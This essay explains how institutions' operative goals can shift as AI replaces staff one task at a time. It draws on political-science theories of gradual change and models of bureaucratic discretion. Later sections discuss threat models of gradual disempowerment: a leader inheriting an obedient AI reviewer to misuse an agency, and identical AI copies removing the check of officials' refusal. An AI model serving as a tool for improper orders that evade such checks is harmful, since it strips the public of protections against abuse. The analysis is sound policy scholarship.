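# How institutions can change their goals as AI replaces their staff piece by piece

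## How can an institution's goal change without anyone deciding to change it?

Government agencies and private firms are handing work from their staff to AI systems, mostly one task or one role at a time. Each transfer is small, and none alters the statute or charter that states what the organisation is for. Together, though, many such transfers could change what the organisation does with its money and powers. Political scientists studied a general form of this problem well before the current wave of AI, because parliaments, agencies and training systems have often changed greatly without any visible break.

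In this literature, an institution is a lasting set of rules, norms and procedures that shapes what people do and that nobody can change easily or at once. Mahoney and Thelen (*Explaining Institutional Change*, 2010) find that nearly every definition includes some idea of persistence. Public agencies and firms are institutions in this sense, and so are the unwritten norms their staff follow.

An institution's formal goal is the purpose stated in its statute, charter or mission statement. Its operative goal is the purpose its decisions actually serve, which may differ from the formal one. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who drew the distinction, called formal goals "official" and thought them "purposely vague and general". Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, adds that operative goals specify where the money will come from and which other goals will lose out.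 A vague goal avoids giving offence, but it gives staff little help in deciding individual cases.

Kerr describes an operative goal diverging from the formal one in the health claims division of a large American insurer. The company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who received too little complained, while those who received too much often kept quiet. A doctor's statement frequently left it unclear which of two operations had taken place, and writing to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which the company also measured. New clerks soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The formal goal was still accuracy, but the operative goal had become something closer to speed without complaints. Managers had chosen the two measures, but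 nothing in Kerr's account suggests that any of them chose the new goal. Kerr tells this as an anecdote and gives no figures on how much the firm overpaid.

### The case against waiting for a shock

Historical institutionalism is a school of political science that explains institutions by tracing how they developed. Its members see institutions mainly as rules that came out of past political struggles, benefit some groups more than others, and are still contested by the losers.

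In the 2000s several members of the school turned against a view then common across the social sciences, including in their own school. On this view, usually called punctuated equilibrium, an institution stays much the same until an outside shock such as a war or revolution breaks it, and then a new arrangement settles in for another long stretch. Schools explained the long quiet periods differently. Some sociologists held that people follow institutional scripts so familiar that they no longer notice them. Rational-choice theorists treated an institution as a situation in which everyone's behaviour is the best response to everyone else's, so nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Avner Greif and David Laitin called it an inescapable conclusion that change in such an institution has to start outside it. Historical institutionalists described "critical junctures", short open periods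 in which actors could choose a path that then constrained their successors. These accounts explain stability rather well but leave slow change from within largely unexplained.

Streeck and Thelen (2005), in the *Introduction* to their collection *Beyond Continuity*, complained that scholars using these tools tended to understate change or to classify what they observed as minor adjustment. The older view doesn't distinguish how fast a change happens from how much is different at the end of it. Streeck and Thelen separated the two questions in a two-by-two table, which Thelen reprinted in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies* (2009).

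| Process of change | Result: continuity | Result: discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Reproduction by adaptation | Gradual transformation |
| Abrupt | Survival and return | Breakdown and replacement |

The collapse of political institutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe is an example of breakdown and replacement. Reproduction by adaptation covers the small repairs that keep an institution working much as before. Streeck and Thelen said little about survival and return, which Guardiancich (2011) later developed as abrupt but limited change that an institution's old logic can survive. They focused on gradual transformation, in which no single step looks like a break but the institution ends up different.

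Thelen came to this kind of change by studying the German system of vocational training. The core of the system was a law that an authoritarian government passed in 1897, which gave no role to industry or organised labour. The law was partly meant to weaken the unions by supporting independent artisans as a political counterweight to a workers' movement that was then quite revolutionary. A century later, the same system helped sustain what Germans call social partnership, the joint management of economic affairs by employers and unions, and it supplied the skills for the country's high-wage manufacturing.

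Thelen found that core elements of Germany's training system survived the twentieth century in recognisable form, through several changes of regime, defeat in two world wars and foreign occupation. The most important revisions came in the quieter years between these upheavals. With so much disruption, Germany should have been a favourable case for the punctuated view. Thelen explains the revisions by a change in the coalition behind the system, as groups that had no part in its founding came to support it and carried it forward for their own purposes. The study covers one country and one set of institutions, so it cannot show how common the pattern is.

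### Four modes of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen sort gradual change into four modes by asking what happens to the old rules and whether anyone introduces new ones.

| Mode | Do the old rules go? | Does anyone neglect them? | Do they work differently in practice? | Do new rules come in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Layering | No | No | No | Yes |
| Drift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
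| Conversion | No | No | Yes | No |

In displacement, new rules replace old ones. This can happen suddenly, as in a revolution, or slowly, when a new arrangement competes with an old one and people switch to it a few at a time. Mahoney and Thelen's example is the growth of market institutions alongside state-controlled ones in China and Cuba.

Layering adds new rules beside or on top of old ones, which stay in force. Reformers often use it when they lack the power to repeal the old rules. For example, if a legislature adds a voucher option to a system of neighbourhood schools, the vouchers may, over the years, undermine those schools and their local financing.

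Drift happens when circumstances change and nobody updates the rules, so the same rules come to have different effects. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the US federal minimum wage. The law does not tie the wage to inflation, so it loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it.

Conversion also leaves the rules unchanged, but people interpret and apply them to serve a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then turned the statute against labour by persuading federal courts that organising a union was in restraint of trade. The German training system is probably closest to conversion, although its rules also changed.

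The scheme is less tidy than the table suggests. For instance, Mahoney and Thelen enter "No" for layering on whether the old rules work differently, but their text describes layering as changing how the original rules structure behaviour. The modes are best treated as pure types that real cases mix. They argue that which mode is likely depends on how much discretion the rules leave to the people who apply them and on whether anyone can block a change. The mode matters a good deal for detecting goal change, because displacement and layering leave traces in the written rules, while a statute that has undergone drift or conversion might read exactly as it did thirty years ago.

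The British House of Lords, Mahoney and Thelen's opening example, shows how the modes can combine. The chamber grew out of informal consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century, and by the early nineteenth its membership was hereditary. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish it and had several chances, but governments made a series of measured reforms instead. A Liberal government cut back the chamber's powers in 1911. A Conservative government added life peers in 1958, which is layering, since the hereditary peers kept their seats. Around the turn of the century a Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers, which looks more like displacement. By 2006 *The Economist* could describe the Lords as a significant defender of civil liberties.

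Three parties took part in the reforms over roughly ninety years, and each reform dealt with the chamber's powers or membership, not with civil liberties. Two of the three changed who sat in the chamber and left its duties alone. The case is limited evidence, because Mahoney and Thelen offer it as an opening illustration, cite a magazine article for the outcome, and do not try to show what each reform contributed. The Lords also never had a mission statement to measure the change against. The case still shows that a body can keep its name and constitutional place while acquiring a role that its earlier critics would have found absurd.

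### Many decisions, none of them about the goal

Institutional goals seldom change without people making decisions. Every step in the history of the Lords was a decision that ministers proposed and Parliament debated. Even drift is often deliberate. Hacker and colleagues define it as a process in which institutions are "deliberately held in place" while their context changes. For example, people who want a lower real minimum wage need only prevent a vote on raising it. In such cases, nobody decides what the institution should be for. Instead, people make decisions about budgets, membership, deadlines and the meaning of a clause, which together determine its operative goal.

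Mahoney and Thelen argue that this kind of change is possible mostly because there is a gap between a rule and its application, and they give several reasons why the gap never closes. No rule can cover every situation, and the people who write rules cannot foresee the conditions in which others will use them. Rules also rest on unwritten shared understandings, and when those shift, an institution can change in practice while its written rules stay the same. Finally, the people who apply a rule often did not design it.

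Robert Lieberman's work on American employment law, which Mahoney and Thelen summarise, illustrates that last reason. The provision of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission nearly failed in Congress, and the version that passed was weak more or less by design. The officials enforcing it then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and the courts read the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Mahoney and Thelen attribute this to how the law was enforced and interpreted. Officials and judges deliberately used the discretion that the law left them.

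Such actors can be hard to spot. Some follow the rules for years because they want to replace them later, and Mahoney and Thelen warn that short-term obedience doesn't show that someone wants the institution to last.

They also allow for change that nobody sought, as an "unintended by-product" of struggles over resources. A related case, from Alan Jacobs's chapter in the same volume, is the financing of Social Security, the American public pension. Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay contributions into the scheme to defend it against populists, who might otherwise have pushed politicians to expand it recklessly. Decades later the populist threat was gone, and the contributions instead protected the scheme from conservatives who wanted to cut it, which was nearly the opposite of the function Roosevelt had intended.

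### What holds an institution in place

Capoccia argues in *When do institutions “bite”?* (2016) that theories of gradual change risk making institutions seem too easy to change. If rules are always ambiguous and losers always contest them, it is hard to see why any institution lasts. He says these theories concentrate on reformers and neglect the means by which incumbents can channel, delay or prevent reform, and he describes two such means.

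Entrenched categories can keep rules from changing in meaning even when some people break them. When many connected laws and policies sort people or conduct in the same way for a long time, the public comes to think in those terms, and a reformer who rejects them sounds radical. Judges and officials, who care about their reputations, have reason to interpret the rules in line with the established categories. Capoccia's example is "militant democracy" in post-war Germany. Since 1949 the constitution, various statutes and the decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court have drawn the same line between legitimate politics and activity that threatens the liberal-democratic order, and the rules on parties, associations, public assembly and civil service employment all follow it. Controversy, especially over the political vetting of civil servants in the 1970s, and neo-Nazi activity in defiance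 of the rules did little to alter what the rules meant over some sixty-five years.

Incumbents who control the timing of a decision may also wait for public interest in reform to fade, as it does after a scandal. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, when shareholder rights were getting unusual attention in the press, the government called for less protection for large shareholders. It negotiated with the managers' associations for two years and reached a compromise much closer to the managers' position. By then the press had lost interest, and lobbying stopped even the compromise from becoming law.

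Capoccia accepts that the theory he criticises is backed by a convincing case that gradual and transformative change is widespread, but he wants to add the conditions under which such change fails to occur. Small steps therefore need not add up to a new goal. He also notes that scholars often cannot agree whether a change was transformative or merely adaptive, because they have not agreed on what the core of the institution was. Anyone who claims that an agency's operative goal has changed therefore needs to say what that goal was before.

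His two brakes protect different things, though. Control over timing keeps rules from changing, but under drift a purpose gets lost because the rules stay the same. Americans who block an update to the minimum wage are using control over timing in this way. Only the entrenchment of categories affects how people apply the rules from day to day, and therefore the operative goal.

Capoccia also observes that an institution does not automatically change when the people in its roles move on, retire or die and others with different ideas and social backgrounds replace them. Turnover alone is therefore poor evidence of a new goal. But the successors he has in mind are also people, who have reputations to protect and think in the same categories as the public they serve.

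## What do staff contribute to an institution's goal?

A benefits officer approves claims, and a machine might do the same. She also decides what the rules mean for an applicant they don't quite fit, brings her own idea of what benefits are for, shows new colleagues how the office works, and may refuse an instruction she thinks is wrong. These contributions affect which purpose the office ends up serving, though job descriptions seldom mention them.

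### Interpreting vague rules

Teachers, police officers and welfare workers are street-level officials, public employees who deal with people directly and have wide discretion over their cases. Lipsky (1980) argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* that these officials' decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

Staff contribute to an institution's goal through many small acts. For example, welfare offices tend to hold down the number of people who seek help, although their staff don't usually tell anyone not to apply. Lipsky says that explaining this result requires looking at what welfare workers actually do. They are trained to respond to each person's needs, but their caseloads are too large for that, so they sort people into types and process each type in bulk. The goal the office pursues in practice comes partly from these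 habits.

Staff can also use discretion deliberately, as officials at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did when they helped strengthen a weak law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let employers use any "professionally developed ability test" that was not designed, intended or used to discriminate, but left unclear whether this covered general aptitude tests unrelated to the job. In its 1966 guidelines, the Commission interpreted the phrase to mean a test that measured skills the job required. Five years later, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court agreed and held that the agency's interpretation deserved "great deference". The Commission could not sue employers until 1972, so interpretation was one of the few tools its staff had.

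### Selection and professional norms

Supervisors see little of what street-level officials do, and pay hardly varies with performance. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates asked why these officials work at all, and why they don't work against the policy. They concluded that the officials' own preferences have "the greatest effect on behavior" (quoted in Prendergast, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, 2004). The social workers in their study ranked clients as the most important influence on how they spent their time. Those who cared most about helping others were more likely to do the unpleasant parts of the job, such as taking paperwork home.

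If preferences matter this much, an agency shapes its operative goal whenever it hires. Professional training also shapes that goal, because social workers, doctors, lawyers and teachers learn to advocate for the people they serve. In a 1964 survey of social workers that Prendergast cites, 83% considered service to clients an important goal, while only 9% said the same of obligations to taxpayers or help to the public in general. So even if a legislature cares equally about need and cost, the people who apply its law will care mostly about need.

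### When is a biased official useful?

In a model by the economist Prendergast, an agency usually does better with staff who are biased for or against their clients than with staff who share its preferences exactly.

The model has three actors. A principal, such as the head of an agency, wants each client to receive a benefit if and only if he qualifies. An official investigates the case and recommends a decision. She can work hard or put in less effort. Hard work is a burden to her, but it makes her recommendation more likely to be right. The client may complain about the result, and the principal then decides whether to look into the case.

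The principal cannot observe effort and finds it expensive to buy with wages. But the official also cares about the client's welfare, with a weight *v* that is positive if she is sympathetic and negative if she is hostile. A sympathetic official works hard if accurate decisions are good for clients, while a hostile one works hard if accuracy is bad for them. Which of the two the agency needs depends on the sign of this expression:

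β₁(1 − ρ₁) + β₀(1 − ρ₀)

β₁ is what a client who qualifies gains from getting the benefit rather than being refused, and β₀ is what a client who does not qualify gains from a refusal. For most benefits β₀ is negative, since people like to receive money even when they are not entitled to it. ρ₁ is the chance that the principal catches and corrects a wrongful refusal, and ρ₀ is the chance that it does so for a wrongful award. If the expression is positive, clients on average gain from accuracy and the agency should hire the most sympathetic officials it can find, while a negative value means it should hire the most hostile.

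| When clients want the benefit | Example | Officials who work hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Only if they qualify | Heart surgery | The most sympathetic |
| At least as much if they don't qualify | Escaping a tax audit or a traffic fine | Usually the most hostile |
| Always, but more if they qualify | Medical tests, visas, welfare | Depends on how easily errors come to light |

Many of the cases in the last row depend on complaints. Suppose a welfare payment is worth 10 to someone who qualifies and 8 to someone who doesn't. If nobody corrects errors, the expression is 10 − 8 = 2, and sympathetic staff are better. If clients can complain, those who were wrongly refused will do so, while those who were wrongly paid will keep quiet, like the overpaid policyholders of Kerr's insurer. If the agency then corrects 40% of wrongful refusals but only 10% of wrongful awards, the expression becomes 10 ×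 0.6 − 8 × 0.9 = −1.2, and hostile staff are better. Harmful mistakes are now reversed more often than favourable ones, so on average clients gain from a careless official.

An agency cannot always get the staff it wants, because applicants know their own sympathies and the agency often doesn't. Prendergast finds that if opinions about clients differ enough, people from both extremes apply and those in the middle stay away. Someone who dislikes a strict welfare policy has a reason to take a job enforcing it, since whoever took it instead would probably enforce it more strictly. This sorting requires staff to have discretion, so he doesn't expect it at a motor vehicle office where employees mostly stamp documents. Higher pay can reduce average effort by attracting people who only want the money, although the published version of the paper (Prendergast 2007) no longer lists this among its main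 results.

The case for biased staff depends on the strong assumption that the principal can always require the official to hand over whatever she has found. In the model, bias therefore affects how hard she looks but never what she reports. A real tax inspector who dislikes taxpayers can slant a report, and then her bias affects the decision. An agency that chose her for her zeal would have acquired her goal as well. Software doesn't need sympathy or hostility to read a file carefully, so an agency that automates the work loses this reason for wanting biased staff.

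### Passing the goal on to newcomers

The US Forest Service was the classic case of an agency that taught its purpose to recruits. In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied rangers who ran districts far from headquarters and from one another, under pressure from local ranchers and loggers. He expected these conditions to fragment the Service, but the rangers mostly followed headquarters' policies. Detailed manuals, work diaries and inspections explained part of this. The Service also recruited trained foresters, moved them often enough that they didn't become attached to one community, and promoted from within. Over time the rangers came to share the Service's goals, at least until it began hiring many people from other professions.

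Colleagues teach newcomers imperfectly, though, and small losses accumulate. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell showed this in a 1961 experiment in which people in a dark room judged how far a stationary point of light seemed to move. They filled most of each group with confederates who gave exaggerated estimates, and the real subjects went along. Then they replaced the members one at a time with new subjects. The exaggeration persisted for several rounds after the last confederate left, but it shrank steadily until the estimates were back to normal.

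Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll formally modelled this process in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). The model's central variable is each member's enculturation, the degree to which they share the organisation's values. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2006) lists the other main inputs as the organisation's growth rate, how selectively it hires, how it socialises new members and how fast people leave. In Harrison and Carroll's version in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, every member influences every other, and the strength of each influence changes with how alike the two people are.

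A simplified equation, with fewer terms than Harrison and Carroll's own, shows how it works. Let C be a person's enculturation, from 0 to 1, and let *s* be how readily he or she learns from others. In each period:

new C = old C + *s* × (weighted average of colleagues' C − old C)

A recruit who starts at 0.4 among colleagues who average 0.8, with *s* at 0.5, moves to 0.6. Suppose that 10% of the staff leave each year and that recruits close half of their gap to the veterans before becoming veterans. If the veterans never change, the gap between veterans and new recruits shrinks by 5% a year (10% × 0.5) and halves in about fourteen years. If recruits close nine-tenths of their gap instead, the gap between veterans and new recruits takes almost seventy years to halve. Without other support, a culture fades at a speed that depends on turnover and teaching. Management can slow the loss by hiring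 people who already share its values, and the loss is also slower if those who don't share them leave first.

In Harrison and Carroll's simulations, cultures usually settled at a stable level even as members came and went. Carroll and Harrison later found that the network of influence was stable too. When they simulated mergers, the two cultures blended faster if the merged firm was shrinking than if it was growing, presumably because growth keeps bringing in people who have learned neither culture. These results follow from the simulations' assumptions and don't measure any real agency.

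The model assumes that people fill the positions. If some positions are never again filled by people, the simplest assumption is that they drop out of the network. An office of 100 people has 9,900 paths of influence, since each person can influence 99 others. An office of 60 has 3,540, so losing 40% of the staff removes 64% of the paths. The average enculturation of the remaining staff need not fall, and it might rise because fewer recruits dilute it. A staff survey could therefore find a strong culture in an office where people make a shrinking share of the decisions.

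The danger is greater if the lost positions are junior. If 10% of staff leave each year and the institution recruits nobody, fewer than half remain after seven years, and nobody has learned the work from those who left.

An AI system might also stay in the network as a member that influences others but learns nothing from them. Staff read its drafts and recommendations every day, while the system stays at whatever level its designers or managers have set. If it supplies a fifth of the influence on each person and *s* is again 0.5, the gap between the staff and the system, leaving hiring aside, shrinks by 10% each period and halves in under seven periods. Eventually the staff adopt the system's view of the job. This could take much longer if people discount advice from a machine, which Carroll and Harrison's rule that influence depends on similarity gives some reason to expect. Nobody seems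 to have tested this extension of the model on real staff.

### Objecting, leaking and resigning

Staff who think their agency has gone wrong have three main options, and Lipsky finds a drawback in each. If they leave, their clients may be left with staff who care less about service. If they stay and comply, they contribute to practices they think unfair or even brutal. Trying to change the agency from within is the hardest option to sustain, and those who try may mistake minor differences for real reform.

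Refusal can matter even when it fails to stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Nixon needed only one willing person, but the two refusals showed the public that something was badly wrong, and within two weeks the administration had to appoint a new special prosecutor. During the same affair Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI, was secretly guiding reporters at the *Washington Post*. All of these men could act because their jobs involved them in the work. The number of such people an order has to get past depends partly on how many roles the institution has handed to AI.

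Job security makes it less risky for staff to object. *Bureaucracy and Development* recounts the sociologist Max Weber's view that officials owed "fealty to the purpose of the office" and received secure tenure in return. Loyalty to that purpose, and not simply to whoever is in charge, allows an official to refuse a superior in the name of the institution.

Economic models of motivation don't explain well why people refuse to take part in something they think is wrong. Prendergast points out that on his assumptions the army should attract pacifists in wartime, since a pacifist in uniform would kill fewer people than whoever would serve in his place. Most pacifists stay away because they don't want to take part in killing at all. People who resign over an order often reason the same way, even when they know a successor will carry it out.

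### When staff bend the goal themselves

Even so, staff do not reliably protect an institution's goal. Lipsky writes that street-level officials under pressure at worst fall into favouritism and stereotyping, which serve the officials or their agency rather than the public. They also adjust their beliefs to fit what they can manage. For example, a teacher with too many pupils may give up on teaching some of them to read and conclude that those children are dull. Newcomers learn such conclusions from their colleagues as they learn the rest of the job. In Jacobs and Campbell's experiment, participants likewise passed on a mistaken exaggeration after the confederates who introduced it had left, though it eventually faded.

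Self-interest has a similar effect. American officials have sometimes moved unspent money out of Congress's sight near the end of the budget year because they would otherwise lose it. *Bureaucracy and Development* notes that critics of large government see bureaucracy as rigid and an obstacle to effective government. The methods that kept Kaufman's rangers loyal could also make them slow to accept new ideas, since few people will object to a service's habits if it recruits and promotes those who think alike.

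Even the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is open to dispute. Supporters can say that its officials rescued the purpose of a law that opponents had weakened in Congress, while critics can say that they replaced the compromise Congress passed with their own goal. Both descriptions fit the record, and choosing between them requires a view of what the law was for. An AI system applying the same statute would also have needed a reading of "ability test", and somebody would have had to choose it. This matters because people who expect AI to be more faithful than staff have cases like this in mind.

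Lipsky accepted in 1980 that much of the public's discontent with street-level officials was deserved. He named further automation as one possible response, but thought society was not prepared to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats". He also blamed the structure of the work more than the officials, especially the demand that they handle many cases with too few resources. An agency that replaces its officials but keeps that demand still has a reason to sort people into types.

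## How do small replacements by AI add up to a different goal?

In a second table, Mahoney and Thelen combine their two conditions for gradual change, discretion and veto possibilities. A veto possibility is a position from which someone can block a change to the rules or to how officials apply them.

| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto possibilities** | Layering | Drift |
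| **Weak veto possibilities** | Displacement | Conversion |

When opponents have a strong veto, a reformer cannot repeal the old rules or openly reinterpret them, but can often add new ones. Social Democrats across Europe kept conservatives from dismantling public pensions but could not stop them from adding voluntary pensions alongside. A veto also does little against drift, because keeping a rule effective takes active work and a veto can only block changes.

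Where nobody can block a change, reformers can replace a precise rule, or keep a vague one and reinterpret it. The US Constitution, for example, gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several states". Reformers used that clause to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s, and since the 1990s the Supreme Court has used it to limit what Congress can do.

Capoccia objects that typologies of this kind rest on the unstated assumption that powerful people subvert a policy on purpose. But a manager who buys document-reading software to clear a backlog isn't trying to subvert a policy. So for automation, the table is more useful for identifying which routes are open than for predicting what anyone will attempt.

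### What automation does to both conditions

Applying Mahoney and Thelen's table to automation is an inference, because they did not write about it. Suppose a law pays unemployment benefit to people who are "actively seeking work", and 500 officials at an agency decide what that means. The officials have high discretion, and they can block a new interpretation, at least in practice, by ignoring it in their own cases. This puts the agency in the drift cell.

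Suppose the agency now gives the decision to software, one type of case at a time. The officials lose both their discretion and their veto, because they no longer handle the cases. Judged only by these officials' position, the agency has moved to the displacement cell, and the software has indeed displaced the unwritten rules they used to decide cases. But the statute is as vague as before, so somebody still has to tell the software how many job applications a week count as "actively seeking". Whoever chooses that number, whether a manager, a designer or a vendor, has high discretion, and few people inside the agency can object, which are the conditions of the conversion cell.

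Research supports parts of this inference. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025), a review of research on city government, concludes that AI reorganises discretion more than it removes it, and warns that some of it may move to less visible places. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, adds that an official could soften a rule for one person, but softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

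Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He cites Mahoney and Thelen on how ambiguity lets people repurpose a rule, and proposes that standard procedures also make repurposing easier, because every office then interprets the rule the same way. A leader who wanted to turn a regulator against political opponents would normally have to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them might leak. If the agency had rebuilt its reviews around a language model, the same leader would inherit a "far more obedient" reviewer.

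Peterson's formal model also suggests that later steps can matter more than earlier ones. Let *x* be the share of the agency's work that the AI review covers, and *s* the degree to which its pass-or-flag decisions are standardised, both from 0 to 1. The probability that a hostile successor finds some harmful course of action that passes review is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η*xs*))

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists without the system, and η is how much the system adds, which good safeguards reduce. An agency can hardly extend the system without standardising more, so *x* and *s* rise together. If they are equal, for example, going from 10% to 20% coverage adds 0.03η to the term in brackets, while going from 80% to 90% adds 0.17η. Standardisation also makes blatant abuse easier to catch. In the model, this benefit can outweigh the danger at first but fall behind it later. These results follow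 from Peterson's assumptions, and he does not test them on real agencies.

Drift also remains possible when an agency automates, because courts and legislatures keep their vetoes. It occurs when the software keeps applying the old rule after circumstances change, and nobody updates the software or the rule. Gualdi and Ong (*AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, 2025) report both drift and conversion in Peru, where the government used a poverty-classification system built for ordinary times to allocate emergency payments during the pandemic. They interviewed only six people, all policymakers or senior officials, which is weak evidence for a claim about what the system caused.

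A series of ordinary automation projects could take an agency down one of the routes in the table through at least five mechanisms. A proxy measure replaces a vague duty, the agency judges each step against the one before, tasks that are hard to automate disappear, objections stop carrying information, and skills decay until the agency cannot go back.

### From a vague duty to a number

A caseworker can act on an instruction to support people in hardship, but software usually needs something it can count, so the agency gives it a proxy such as days to payment or overpayments prevented. People also end up serving proxies, as Kerr's insurance clerks did. But those clerks had the whole claim in front of them, and one who cared could still have written to the doctor.

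The choice of proxy tends to favour some purposes over others. Dedyaev argues that money saved and violations detected are easy to count, and that politicians can take credit for them within a budget year. A crisis that never happened is much harder to present. New York's labour department, for example, publicised more than $36 billion in prevented unemployment fraud but could not document the figure when the state's auditor asked.

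Dedyaev examined six state and county systems and coded them all himself. Two of his findings limit the argument. In Illinois, where the system assigns patients to health plans and imposes no penalties, punitive measures did not dominate. In Los Angeles County, a research laboratory affiliated with a homelessness programme measures the harm the programme prevents, and officials can present those results too. So the bias seems to come from what budget offices routinely ask for, and an agency willing to pay for better measurement can correct it.

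Proxies also get sharper as automation spreads, more because of staffing than policy. A typical system scores each case, passes high scores, fails low ones, and sends the doubtful cases in between to a person. Peterson expresses the limit on human review as *xq* ≤ *H*, where *x* is the share of all cases that go through the system, *q* is the share of those that it sends to a person, and *H* is the share of all cases that the available reviewers can handle.

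Suppose that reviewers can handle 10% of the caseload and the system flags 20% of its cases as doubtful. The reviewers can keep up until the system covers half of all cases. To extend it to the rest, the agency must either hire more reviewers or narrow the band of scores that count as doubtful until it contains only 10% of cases. If the agency narrows the band, the system will decide half of the formerly doubtful cases by a threshold, though the managers who approved the change may have thought they were only deciding how many staff to employ.

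### Each step is judged against the last one

A hypothetical benefits office receives claims from 8,000 eligible people each year and grants 90% of them. Over several years, it makes eight replacements, including an online form in place of the counter, software that reads documents, a chatbot that answers the phone, and a program that closes incomplete claims. Each replacement cuts the grant rate by 3% of its current value. Before approving one, managers compare it with current practice, and they reject it if the grant rate would fall by more than 5%.

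| Replacements made | Grant rate | Eligible people refused | Fall since the last step | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 800 | – | – |
| 1 | 87.3% | 1,016 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 84.7% | 1,226 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 1,626 | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 6 | 75.0% | 2,003 | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 70.5% | 2,357 | 3.0% | 21.6% |

The alarm never sounds, even though by the end the office refuses nearly three times as many eligible people as it did at the start, an increase of about 1,560 a year. An alarm with the same 5% limit would have sounded at the second replacement if it had compared each result with the original 90%.

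Managers were asked whether this step does damage, and testing the new system against current practice is a normal and reasonable way to find out. Comparing results with the original baseline also has drawbacks. A recession or a change in the law would trigger a warning, and somebody would have to work out each time whether the cause was harmless.

The example depends on three assumptions. First, every step lowers the rate. If four steps had cut it by 3% and four had raised it by 3%, the office would have ended at 89.7%. Small changes therefore add up only if they are biased in one direction, and the preference for countable savings is one possible source of that bias. Second, the errors affect different people. If all eight systems' errors had affected the same claimants, the rate would have stayed at 87.3%. Third, the office knows who is eligible, which a real office does not.

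The third assumption matters more than it may seem. If the office could count wrongful refusals directly, the first replacement would raise the count from 800 to 1,016, or 27%, and even the step-by-step alarm would sound. But a real office sees only its total refusals. If it also rightly refuses 8,000 unqualified applicants both before and after the replacement, the total rises from 8,800 to 9,016, or 2.5%, which looks like normal variation.

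A lower grant rate doesn't by itself show that the office's goal has changed, since eight unlucky errors would produce the same figures. But its operative goal has changed if it corrects wrongful awards within weeks and leaves wrongful refusals for years because refusals cost it no money. Its decisions then do more to save money than to pay people what the law promises.

*AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (Bate and Lloyd, 2026) describes a similar process when people use AI for writing at work. In one example, a manager drafts performance feedback with AI to avoid a hard conversation. In another, a sole trader answers customers instantly with generated replies, and good service eventually comes to mean a fast reply. Bate and Lloyd expect many such choices to produce "a new normal we did not consciously choose". The opinion article offers no measurements, but its examples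 cover firms and involve standards that nobody had written down as a number.

### Work that nobody listed

Besides deciding claims, counter staff at the invented office noticed when someone could not read the form, told people they had to refuse about other benefits, and rang claimants about missing payslips. None of this was in the specification for the online form, because nobody had listed it as a task. When the counter closes, this work stops, and the minutes of the meeting that closed it will probably leave this out and cover only opening hours.

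This mechanism is largely an inference, with some related evidence. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* cites research in which caseworkers noted that predictive scores drew attention to "easier" clients, which undermined equity, and reports similar evidence from Swiss employment agencies. The caseworkers still had the hard cases, but the scores made those cases less rewarding to work on.

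Automation can also have the opposite effect, as agencies often promise. If software handles the routine claims, staff can spend more time on the difficult ones, but only if the agency keeps their posts, which is a budget decision. Current AI systems can also do many tasks that earlier software could not, such as phoning a claimant about a payslip. With these systems, the tasks most at risk of being lost may be those nobody thought to describe, more than those that are technically hard.

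### When nobody objects

An official who objects to an instruction risks her standing with her boss, and one who resigns gives up her salary. Because officials have something to lose, other people treat these acts as evidence that something is wrong. An AI system has no salary to give up. It might raise concerns if its designers want it to, but a concern is weaker evidence when raising it carries no risk, and a manager who receives hundreds of them may stop reading. A manager who is used to treating silence as consent may keep doing so after most of the people who could have objected have left.

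*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automating soldiers and police would weaken two checks on a government. Those forces can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government, so it cannot antagonise them too much. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) extends the point to ordinary agencies, whose ways of serving their purposes depend on officials who answer for their own actions.

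The framework also cites Max Weber's ideal of a civil servant who executes an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". On this view, a low rate of refusal is good. An elected government should not have to win over every clerk before its laws take effect, and some of the friction that AI removes is plain obstruction. The case for preserving refusal is strongest for improper orders, meaning those that are unlawful or plainly contrary to the institution's formal goal.

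Suppose carrying out such an order takes 100 officials, and each has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that none refuses is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If copies of one AI model fill all 100 posts, and the model also has a 2% chance of refusing but every copy behaves alike, the chance that none refuses is 98%.

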